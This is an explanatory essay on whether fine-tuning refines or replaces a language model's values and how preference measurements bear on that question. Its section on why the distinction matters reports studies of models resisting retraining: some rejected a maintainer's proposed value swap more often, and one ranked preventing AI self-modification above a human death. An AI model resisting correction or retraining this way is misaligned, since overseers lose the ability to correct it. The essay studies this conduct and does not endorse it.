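# Whether training refines or replaces a model's values: measurement without a ground truth

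## What would it mean for training to refine a model's values rather than replace them?

Developers turn a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, into an assistant through several rounds of training. Each round can change what advice the assistant gives, which requests it refuses, and how it weighs honesty against kindness. People describe such a change either as refining the model's values, so that it holds the same values in a clearer form, or as replacing them with different ones. The only evidence of what the model valued before the change comes from its own behavior, internals and statements, and these can disagree.

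A *value* here is a lasting tendency to treat some considerations as counting for or against an action. This definition deliberately leaves open whether a model has values in any stronger sense. *Refinement* is a change that keeps the earlier values and makes them more definite, more consistent or better applied. *Replacement* is a change that leaves the model guided by different values, not derived from the earlier ones. Both are relative to a *baseline*, the model's state before the training in question.

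### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers train a network on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for one fully open family of models. The developers pretrained these models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then used another 100 billion for "midtraining" on text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

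Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this as teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers.

In preference optimization, each training item holds two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and training shifts the model toward the chosen one. Direct preference optimization, a common version, trains the model directly on these pairs. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score responses.

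In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a learned reward model or from a fixed rule, such as a check that a sum is correct.

The later stages of training are small compared with the first. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of 56 days, and everything afterwards took about nine, including repeat runs to tune the settings. *Fine-tuning* in the broad sense means any of this later work, in which an already trained model is trained further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. Because there are several stages, anyone who claims that training changed a model's values has to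 specify which stage, and therefore which baseline, they mean.

### Why the distinction matters

An agent that values something has a reason to keep valuing it, because a later version with other values will pursue other things. This gives it grounds to resist replacement, but much weaker grounds to resist refinement, which by definition keeps the earlier values and serves them better. Whether a model cooperates with its own retraining may therefore depend on whether it classifies the retraining as refinement or replacement.

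Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, come close to testing this. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to when a model uses it. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments. One version told the model that it *is* its stable preferences, and that changing them would produce a different individual. The researchers then described a maintainer who proposes to swap the model's preferences for different ones, at no cost to performance. Models trained on this version rejected the proposal 24 percentage points more often than the same models without the training. Across the five self-conceptions in the study, resistance to changes that left the trained "self" alone fell more often than it rose, so the training did not make the models more resistant to change in general.

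These are choices in written scenarios, and the scenario offered only replacement. The experiment did not test whether a model would accept refinement more readily. Under this self-conception, any change of preferences ends the individual, so a model that took it literally could not count any such change as refinement. It could consistently describe training as replacement even if its developers sincerely believed they had sharpened its values.

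Developers also have a stake in the wording, because "refined" suggests that whatever trust the old model earned carries over to the new one, while "replaced" suggests that testing should start again.

### The candor example

A hypothetical assistant used to praise its users' plans. It told someone who wanted to put their savings into a restaurant that the idea was inspiring. After a round of fine-tuning, it objects that the lease is long and that the budget leaves no room for a slow first year.

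On one reading, the assistant always cared about the user's good. It used to treat encouragement as the way to help, and it now helps better because it has learned that encouragement alone can do harm. On the other reading, the assistant used to want to please, and training replaced that wish with honesty.

Suppose researchers then make three observations. The assistant is candid in most settings but still tells grieving users what they want to hear. The network still has a *representation* of user welfare, meaning a pattern of activity that carries information about it, but this pattern affects decisions less than it did before training. When asked, the assistant says "I always valued honesty," which is a *self-report*, or a statement about its own values.

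| Observation | If training refined its values | If training replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Not candid with grieving users | Care for the user shows it when candor would hurt | The old wish to please survives where the new training did not reach |
| Welfare pattern persists, with less influence | The old value is still there | Something else now makes the decisions |
| "I always valued honesty" | A rough report of a real continuity | A new value projected onto the past |

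The self-report fits the first reading less well than it seems to, because that reading says the assistant always valued the user's *good*. A long-standing attachment to honesty would be a third reading, in which the assistant valued honesty all along but something kept it from being honest.

### Continuity of content

The most natural criterion is whether the old values survive. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, an essay arguing that human values are malleable, gives an example of each kind of change. Anna eats meat, comes to see animals as mattering morally, and becomes a vegetarian, so a new value has replaced an old one on the same issue. Clara refines a value she already had when she extends her understanding of honesty from not knowingly saying false things to not deceiving people even without a literal falsehood. In a third case, which is neither replacement nor refinement, Bob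 values courage and comes to value compassion as well. Ammann calls this value development. The candor example could be like Bob's, in that training may have added honesty to an intact wish to please, with honesty taking precedence most of the time.

For Ammann, refinement is a real change. Clara could have refined honesty in another direction, for example by forming a view about white lies or about whether it matters that a person is honest gladly or reluctantly. If only one direction had been possible, one could say that she had the refined value all along in latent form. Developers can easily produce different refinements in a language model by training copies of it on different examples. So evidence that training refined what a model valued does not establish the stronger claim that the model always had the refined value.

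Whether a value has survived is also harder to judge than Clara's case suggests. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent can come to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The agent trades simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which subsumes many ordinary moral intuitions under maximizing welfare. Suppose someone who valued honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever that is useful. Honesty still figures in their thinking and may still govern most of what they say, so a count of honest statements could miss that they no longer value honesty as an end.

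Values can also narrow. If a model that values acquiring resources is fine-tuned in settings where money is the only resource, it may lose the broad value and pursue only money. Ngo calls this value concretization. An observer could mistake it for a value becoming more definite, which is one sign of refinement. Ngo presents both processes as speculation about how AI systems might develop. He also uses a stronger definition of a value than the one above: something the agent finds desirable in itself.

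Readers of Ngo's essay disputed whether the old values would be lost at all. One commenter argued that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z has no reason to care instead about some W that generates them. The agent would use W as a shortcut for planning and keep checking it against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that finding the broader concept changes the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people's idea that organisms were well suited to their surroundings was mixed with theology. After Darwin, the idea itself was different, because the old one had never been fully specified. Ngo argued that the same is true of two moral rules that conflict when nothing specifies which takes priority. The disagreement is about whether the earlier value was definite enough for a later one to preserve or depart from.

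The criterion is also hard to apply because a shared word does not show shared content. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes this point about people who both claim to value "honesty", and proposes comparing what each attends to when making a choice. What the assistant means by "honesty" needs the same scrutiny.

The other difficulty is that one can always find continuity by appealing to a deeper value. In an example of Ammann's, someone wants a yellow box because they believe it holds chocolates, and loses interest on learning that it is empty. Their wish for chocolates hasn't changed, and it explains both attitudes. But any change can be explained this way if one is free to posit a deeper value such as pleasure, and Ammann objects that such an account "explains too much (and thereby nothing at all)". The claim that an assistant "always cared about the user's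 good" is open to the same objection. It has content only if the supposed deeper value would have ruled something out at the time, for instance if the earlier assistant would have stopped praising a plan once it learned that the praise was harming the user.

### The process of change

Another criterion is how the new values came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), the abstract of a workshop paper about human values, holds that some value changes are legitimate and others are not. In an example from that line of argument, two people come to love jazz. One suspects that jazz has something to offer, listens for weeks, and could stop at any time. A cult that reveres jazz uses psychological techniques and drugs on the other. The two may end up with identical tastes, so a test of content cannot separate the cases, which differ in how far each person steered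 the change.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who talk with AI systems. Under its scoring rubric, distortion of a user's values does not include clarifying values the user already held, shifts that follow from correcting a factual mistake, or moral learning in which the user reflects on the AI's perspective and feels that the new view authentically represents them, *even if their position changed*. A change can therefore be acceptable under the rubric even if it would count as replacement when judged by continuity of content.

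Applying this to a model assumes that something in training corresponds to being moved by reasons. Every stage of training adjusts weights, so in a thin sense every stage overwrites. Ngo suggests that a real difference might lie in whether the model reasons its way to the change. Gradient descent, the procedure that nudges weights toward better scores, might reorganize a model's values without any reasoning by the model. Or the model might think through how to trade off its goals in a new situation, and training might then fix its conclusions in the weights. In the candor example, the assistant might have worked out in its written reasoning that flattery was costing users money, and training might have reinforced that conclusion. Or training might have given a higher score to any reply that contained an objection, which looks much more like overwriting.

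Behavior can also change while values stay the same. A person held at gunpoint acts against their values without giving them up, and Ammann sets such cases aside as "pretend" change. Similarly, a model could go along with training while its old tendencies remain.

### Endorsement

One can also ask whether the agent approves of the change, but the answer may depend on when one asks. The jazz lover in the cult may be content with the result, though the same person would have been appalled by it a year earlier.

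Asking the later model whether it endorses its values is easier than asking the earlier one. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic showed several of its models the constitution, the document that sets out the values the company trains for, and asked whether they endorsed it. Mythos Preview opened all 25 responses with "yes", but in each one it also raised the problem of asking a model to judge the specification that had shaped it. In one it asked, "How much can my 'yes' mean?" If training produced the endorsement, the model would give it whether training had refined the earlier values or replaced them.

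Developers can avoid that circle by asking the earlier model, if they kept a copy. But in interviews that Anthropic reports in the same document, Mythos Preview consistently said that asking earlier models for their opinions is not meaningful because they lack consistent beliefs. If that is true, the earlier model may have no verdict worth having, but if it is false, the later model is discounting the only testimony that could contradict its own.

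The three criteria can conflict in a single case. Suppose the developers of the candid assistant simply rewarded objections, but the assistant still cares about the user and now approves of the result. Content and later endorsement suggest refinement, but the process looks like overwriting. Suppose instead that the assistant came to value honesty by reasoning about the user's good, and now tells the truth even when that helps nobody. The assistant learned to value honesty and approves of the change, but its original concern for the user no longer guides it. Two people may agree on every fact of such a case and disagree about whether the value was refined or replaced only because they differ over which criterion should count.

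### What a measurement would have to show

When people disagree about the facts, they can usually check the measurement against a *ground truth*, an independently established answer. Doctors, for example, can compare a screening test with a later biopsy. There is no comparable check for the values the assistant had before its fine-tuning. It helps to have a saved copy of the earlier model, because researchers can ask it new questions and examine its internals, but this gives them only more evidence of the same kinds.

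Without a ground truth, evaluating a model's values depends heavily on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A test that counts objections to bad plans measures how often the assistant objects. Showing that it also measures honesty or care for the user requires a separate argument, and measurement theorists disagree about what such an argument must contain.

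Even better tests may not settle whether training refined or replaced a model's values. There may be a fact that the available evidence does not settle (*underdetermination*), or there may be no fact at all (*indeterminacy*). Ammann draws a closely related distinction using the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious, and who might grow into a pacifist or into someone who wants a strong state to keep the peace. The later values may already be latent in the child, where an observer cannot see them, or the uncertainty may be "in the territory", meaning that the child's present inclinations really could develop either way.

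Her point is about what the child will come to value, but it can also be applied to what the assistant valued before the fine-tuning. When it praised the restaurant plan, it may have been serving the user's good as best it could, or it may have wanted to please. If one of these is true and the surviving evidence is too thin to show which, further experiments on a saved copy could help. But the assistant's tendencies may have been too unformed for either description to be true. In that case, no experiment would show which value the fine-tuning had kept or discarded, and anyone who still wanted a verdict would have to adopt a convention for reaching one.

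## Did the model have settled values before training?

Judging whether fine-tuning kept or discarded a model's values requires knowing what those values were beforehand, but the model may not have had one definite set. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by many different authors, so it will continue a sermon or a swindler's letter, depending on which it is given. Both continuations express values, and there is no more reason to attribute one set to the model than the other.

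Training a model as an assistant narrows this range but does not eliminate it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a chat model choose between pairs of outcomes while answering as different American politicians, then used the choices to calculate how much each simulated politician valued each outcome. The scores for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. A short instruction produced these differences, with no change to the model's weights.

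An actor can play a miser without being one, so when an assistant imitates a character on request, that is weak evidence of what it values when nobody gives it a role. But even without a role, its answers can vary with the task, the wording and the order of the options. If they vary enough, there may be no single baseline for later training to refine or replace.

### The case for coherent values

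The main experiment of Mazeika and colleagues is the best-known evidence that models have settled preferences. It used 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The researchers asked each model to choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, leaving the model's ordinary randomness on, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

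They then fitted a Thurstonian model to these frequencies. It gives every outcome x a utility that fluctuates from one choice to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give 50%, and the chance rises toward 100% as the gap between the averages grows relative to the noise. If the formula predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking plus noise is a good description of the model's behavior.

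The fit improved as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Translating or rephrasing the questions, adding typing errors and changing the option labels also left the rankings much the same. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

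Some models answered "A" regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into 50% for each option, and it made the fitted utilities more accurate. This supports the idea that position determines the answer when preference is weak. It doesn't establish that GPT-4o was exactly indifferent, because the model may never have ranked the two options. Adding a small bonus to one option should tip the choice of an indifferent model, but a model that had never ranked them might still have no preference. Steps of thousands of dollars are too coarse to distinguish the two cases.

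Later work confirmed the rankings but cast doubt on whether they act as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

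Three AI judges compared the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the incentive had no detectable effect. The models could have written better, since texts written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. A value, as defined earlier, has to count for or against actions, and these rankings did not appear to influence how much effort the models made.

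The model's work did suffer when winning would fund something harmful. Judges preferred it to the model's work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, without consulting the fitted rankings. So models can respond to what a task will bring about, even though an outcome's position in a long ranking predicts little about how hard they work.

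Other studies find stable priorities at a coarser level. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), three models put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection in everyday dilemmas from all four advice forums in the study. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, but adds that no single fixed set of scores describes their values accurately.

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that developers had already trained as assistants. It can support a claim about the baseline for another round of fine-tuning, as in the candor example, but it is weak evidence of what a purely pretrained model values.

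### How much depends on the context

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the rankings stay the same when the task changes. Five models answered the same two-way questions, either as standalone questions or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and they made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

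One experiment had models compare 15 countries on traits such as life expectancy and having "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts (37%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 10% when the researchers only reworded the prompts and 5% when they only changed the sampling randomness. Changing the context therefore had an effect well beyond that of the minor variations Mazeika and colleagues had checked.

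The other experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. That figure is high partly because each outcome had ten pairs of contexts in which to change. Of all the individual comparisons, 21.9% showed a significant change.

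Exchange rates between outcomes were less stable. Mazeika and colleagues had fitted a curve relating quantity to utility for each good, and used the curves to calculate, for example, how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another. Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler measure, the ratio of two outcomes' utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The average difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

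Some of the shifts are directly relevant to retraining. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts. Two people who each measured a different context could reach very different views of how strongly the model favored keeping an AI's values as they were.

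A question with no stated task is better treated as one more context than as a measure of the model's true position. The rankings it produced diverged from those in other contexts more than any except the Reddit post's. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the school essay changes what the model prefers, or whether the model keeps its preference and writes what it predicts such an essay should contain. In the second case, the model could have a settled baseline that its essays don't reveal.

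Human answers shift in similar ways. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. The figure was 73% when respondents were first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Armstrong suggests that most respondents had mild attachments to both press freedom and national security, and that the first question made one of them more salient. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one.

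### Order, labels and wording

A rigid habit, as well as indecision, can produce a choice rate near 50%. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, ran 960 investment prompts on 30 models. Each prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, the small model Qwen3-4B kept a stable preference when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

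The next version of the test added a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. Its answers depended on the position of the options, and the size of the reward and the style of the labels made almost no difference. Only frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple either-or rule that failed at longer horizons.

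This experiment measured whether choices fit a stated deadline, which is closer to measuring competence than values. Applying the result to values requires assuming that a model which falls back on position here lacks a settled preference about money and time, rather than failing to reason about the deadline. Qwen3-4B's stable choices without a deadline are evidence against that assumption.

Wording can have a much larger effect than order. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compares different framings of the same underlying problem across 82 models. The models took pro-social actions 68.8% of the time under a cooperative framing and 4.3% under an instrumental one, which stresses individual gain. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since the wording can change how a model interprets the task.

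*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to separate sensitivity to wording from randomness. The researchers gave models some of the same scenarios again after three to four weeks. A model that repeats its answers to identical prompts but changes them when a scenario is presented differently is sensitive to framing. If it changes its answers to identical prompts, it is unstable even with the framing fixed. More sampling can average out randomness, but it won't remove sensitivity to framing.

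### One ranking or several

Fitted utilities treat inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models two factual tasks, a comparison of jokes, and moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. Their test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model tends to choose A over B and B over C. If each choice comes from fixed scores plus independent noise of the same kind for every option, the model must choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B, and at least as often as it chooses B over C.

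In nearly all cases, the models broke the rule more than such noise could explain, including when the researchers held the prompt and the order of options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a model in which each answer draws on one of up to five rankings. In most cases, this model predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

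This is compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Choices can break the rule without forming a cycle, and a Thurstonian model with a single ranking can produce such choices if some outcomes are noisier than others. Several rankings also do not necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also had more than one ranking of American cities by population, with Denver third in two and 41st in another. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent confirmation of the rankings they inferred.

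### Values with and without instructions

If instructions can change which values a model expresses, one might look for its own values in what it expresses without instructions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared what happens inside the network in the two cases. They had models answer 26,334 opening messages from real conversations twice, once with no system prompt and once with an instruction to prioritize one of the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as benevolence or power.

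Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. For each value, the researchers took the average internal activity during answers that expressed it and subtracted the average during answers that did not. This gave a "value vector", a direction in the network's activity associated with expressing that value. They computed separate vectors for answers with and without instructions, then added each to the network's activity to see whether it changed what the model said.

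In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the unprompted vector raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points across five languages, while adding the prompted vector raised them by 2.21. Removing from each vector the part that pointed in the same direction as the other reduced these gains to 0.47 points for the unprompted vector and 1.62 for the prompted one. When the model answered in its own words, on a ten-point scale, what remained of each vector had almost the same effect, at 0.48 and 0.52 points. The prompted vector's advantage therefore depends partly on the test's format.

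For each value, the direction common to the prompted and unprompted vectors seems to represent much of the value's content. Across the ten values, these common directions fell roughly into the circular arrangement that Schwartz's theory predicts, with similar values close together. The part specific to unprompted answers was associated with more varied vocabulary, and the part specific to prompted answers with following instructions.

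The procedure produced an unprompted vector for all ten values, including ones that Schwartz's theory places in opposition, so having such a vector can't distinguish a value the model holds from one it can merely express. "Unprompted" means only that there was no system prompt. The user's message still supplied context, and these models had already been through assistant training. Han and colleagues show that a model uses some of the same internal mechanisms to express a value whether or not it is told to, much as a person draws on the same concept of loyalty in a sincere speech and in a debating exercise.

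### Refinement as filling gaps

A forced choice makes a model pick a value even if it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values in the abstract. The models gave one of these answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. The researchers then ranked values using only the comparisons in which a model picked one. These rankings usually matched the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas better than rankings made without the neutral options. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

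When the models could decline to choose in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, so it is unclear how many of their forced choices reflected a preference. A "depends" answer is also ambiguous, because a model might have a definite preference for honesty in one kind of situation and for kindness in another.

One way to allow for gaps is to describe the baseline as a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Training refines the ordering if it keeps every existing preference and ranks at least one previously unranked pair. Reversing an existing preference counts as replacement. For example, if a model preferred honesty to flattery but had no settled view on honesty versus tact, training could give it that view and still count as refinement, as long as the model kept preferring honesty to flattery.

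This definition covers only the part of refinement in which values become more definite. It leaves out the case where a definite preference gives way to a gap, which is neither an extension nor a reversal. Whether a change counts as a reversal also depends on what the ordering ranks. In the candor example, the assistant used to choose praise over objection and now does the opposite, so an ordering of its replies shows a reversal. But if it always preferred that users keep their savings, an ordering of outcomes might not show one.

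### Where to set the threshold

Even with the options fixed, someone has to decide how often a model must choose A over B for this to count as a preference. In an invented example, a model picks A over B 58% of the time, B over C 71%, and A over C 66% before training. After training, the figures are 35%, 80% and 62%, so it now picks B over A 65% of the time.

| Rate needed for a preference | Before training | After training | Verdict |
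|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A over B, B over C, A over C | B over A, B over C, A over C | Replacement: A over B has been reversed |
| 60% | B over C, A over C | B over A, B over C, A over C | Refinement: the gap between A and B has been filled |
| 64% | B over C, A over C | B over A, B over C | Neither: A over C has lapsed |
| 70% | B over C | B over C | No change |

The rows describe the same model. Under the 55% threshold, it preferred A to B before training, and training overturned that preference. Under the 60% threshold, it had no preference between A and B until training gave it one.

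Collecting more answers does not remove the problem. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval around 58% runs from about 48% to 68%, so researchers could not tell whether the true rate was above or below either threshold. With 10,000 answers, the interval runs from 57% to 59%, which still lies between the 55% and 60% thresholds.

If researchers count any rate reliably above 50% as a preference, whether a change is a refinement or a replacement can depend on how many answers they collect. With 100 answers, 58% is not reliably above 50%, so A and B are unranked and the change is a refinement. With 1,000 answers, the confidence interval is about 55% to 61%, so the 58% counts as a preference and the same change is a replacement. As samples grow, smaller leanings count as preferences and the gaps in the model's ranking disappear.

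A graded measure avoids this by reporting how far each rate moved: down 23 percentage points for A over B, up 9 for B over C, and down 4 for A over C. This keeps information that is lost in a verdict. However, a 23-point fall could also take a rate from 88% to 65%, which would weaken a preference without reversing it. To distinguish the two cases, researchers again need a threshold for where preference begins. If they set it at exactly 50%, a shift from 51% to 49% counts as a replacement.

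Any single rate may also mix different contexts. Suppose that before training, the model chose A over B 90% of the time when giving advice and 26% of the time when writing essays. If each context supplied half the questions, the average would be 58%. If training cut the advice figure to 44% and left the essay figure alone, the average would fall to the example's 35%. With a 60% threshold, the pooled figures show a gap being filled, but the model has lost a strong preference for A when giving advice. The example's invented figures hint at such mixing because they break the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested. Under that rule, a model that picks A over B 58% of the time and B over C 71% of the time should pick A over C at least 71% of the time, but this one does so 66% of the time.

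The threshold matters much less for strong preferences. If a model picks A over B 95% of the time before training and 5% of the time afterwards, in every context tested, this is a reversal under any threshold up to 95%. For weaker preferences, researchers can fix the threshold and the contexts before seeing the results, and report whether other reasonable choices would change the verdict. The same decisions arise in studies that track preferences through several stages of training, such as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). Whether one threshold could be correct, rather than just agreed on, is a philosophical question that more data about the model's choices would not answer.

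## What does a change in a model's choices show about its values?

Suppose a model had settled preferences before fine-tuning, and its choices afterwards differ by more than any reasonable threshold. Its behavior has changed, and with enough saved copies researchers can find when this happened. This does not by itself show that its values changed, because a model can also choose differently after learning a new fact or becoming quicker to refuse.

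### Changes of stance during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through training by asking them contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They turned 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries into questions and sampled 50 on each of 11 topics, for a total of 550. At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

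The researchers define a model's value on a topic as its average probabilities for the three stances. *Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these averages over a stage of training:

M = v(after) − v(before)

*Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the stance comes close to the highest or lowest level it reaches.

Supervised fine-tuning changed stances early and sometimes by a lot. When a small Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration. Bhatia and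 colleagues suggest that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the model in the WildChat conversations, which often avoided taking sides.

Preference optimization mostly changed less than supervised fine-tuning did. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two popular preference datasets: direct preference optimization (DPO); proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that makes no comparison with the starting model. On immigration, PPO moved about a tenth of the probability from neutral to supportive, and DPO moved about as much from neutral to opposed. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes the values a model expresses, and that preference optimization rarely re-aligns them. But in their own results, SimPO raised support on climate change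 by 27 points, which is not small compared with the 38 points above.

The researchers attribute the small effects to the datasets, in which the chosen and rejected responses often take the same stance and differ only in style or tone. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one response supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supportive responses were the chosen ones, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. When the opposing responses were chosen, DPO moved the model toward opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance. PPO had almost no effect in either case, though it had more when the researchers weakened its penalty. SimPO raised support by 15 points, slightly less than the 18 points it produced with ordinary data. The lack of contrast explains why DPO had done so little, but it doesn't explain the results for the other two methods.

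These are all changes of stance, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the same stance can rest on different values. Their method puts opposition to immigration in one category whether the grounds are economic or cultural. A stance can also change while the underlying values stay the same. A model that learned neutrality from WildChat may have lost a political leaning, or may have kept it and learned not to take sides. Like pooling choice rates across contexts, averaging can hide changes, since opposite shifts on different questions can leave the drift magnitude at zero.

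### How much is refusal?

In 2026, researchers ran a finer-grained test on the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3 after pretraining and after each of four later stages: supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning.

The test consists of 43,960 user requests, each of which forces an implicit choice between two of 265 values. For every request, a Claude model had written 14 sample replies, ranging from strongly opposing each value to strongly favoring it. A judge model used these samples to place Olmo's reply on a scale from 0 to 6 for both values, and the value with the higher position won. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which turns the results of many such contests into a ranking. It gives each value *i* a score s(i) so that

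P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The ranking can show that honesty rose relative to loyalty, but a model that came to express every value more weakly could keep the same scores.

Olmo's ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. DPO therefore had a larger effect here than it usually did for Bhatia and colleagues. This fits their finding that DPO's effect depends on the preference data, although the two studies measure different things.

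Instruction fine-tuning, which included safety examples, moved Olmo toward values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma. DPO moved it back toward values such as luxury and sexual freedom. A change in how readily the model refuses requests explains much of this movement more simply than two broad changes in moral outlook, because a single tendency to refuse or comply can raise or lower many values at once. For some values, the sample reply that favored the value most strongly was a refusal. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining a request. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favorable sample replies that were refusals. Across 12 frontier models, many of the value rankings correlated strongly with these scores, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

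The researchers then rewrote the test so that requests were less likely to provoke refusals and none of the sample replies was a refusal. Changes in the ranking still followed the refusal scores, though less closely. Something broader than refusal had apparently changed too, which the researchers call an underlying safety factor. The 265 scores are still far fewer than 265 independent pieces of evidence about a model's values. A model that refuses more often may be applying an old concern about harm more strictly, or it may have learned a new rule with no such concern behind it, and the ranking could be the same in both cases.

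The purpose of the training data doesn't reliably show what changed, either. In one experiment, researchers trained Olmo on preference pairs in which the chosen reply was safer than the rejected one, but the model became less safe. Even the chosen replies were much less safe than the ones it would have given on its own.

### Side effects on other values

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained models toward one value at a time and looked at what else changed. They had a language model label the values in the responses of four preference datasets. For each of 15 target values, they kept the pairs in which only one response expressed the value. They then used DPO to train eight open-weight models to prefer that response, and labeled the values in the models' answers to 6,360 requests about political issues.

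Models trained toward honesty also often expressed respect and transparency, and models trained toward justice often expressed fairness. Models refused harmful requests more often when trained toward empathy, honesty or legality. They refused less often when trained toward violence or deception, and even less often when trained toward creativity.

All 15 target values, including honesty, made the models' language more empathetic and validating on average. This complicates the candor example, because training an assistant to be honest might also make it more reassuring. Tests of honesty and of the wish to please could then both show an increase.

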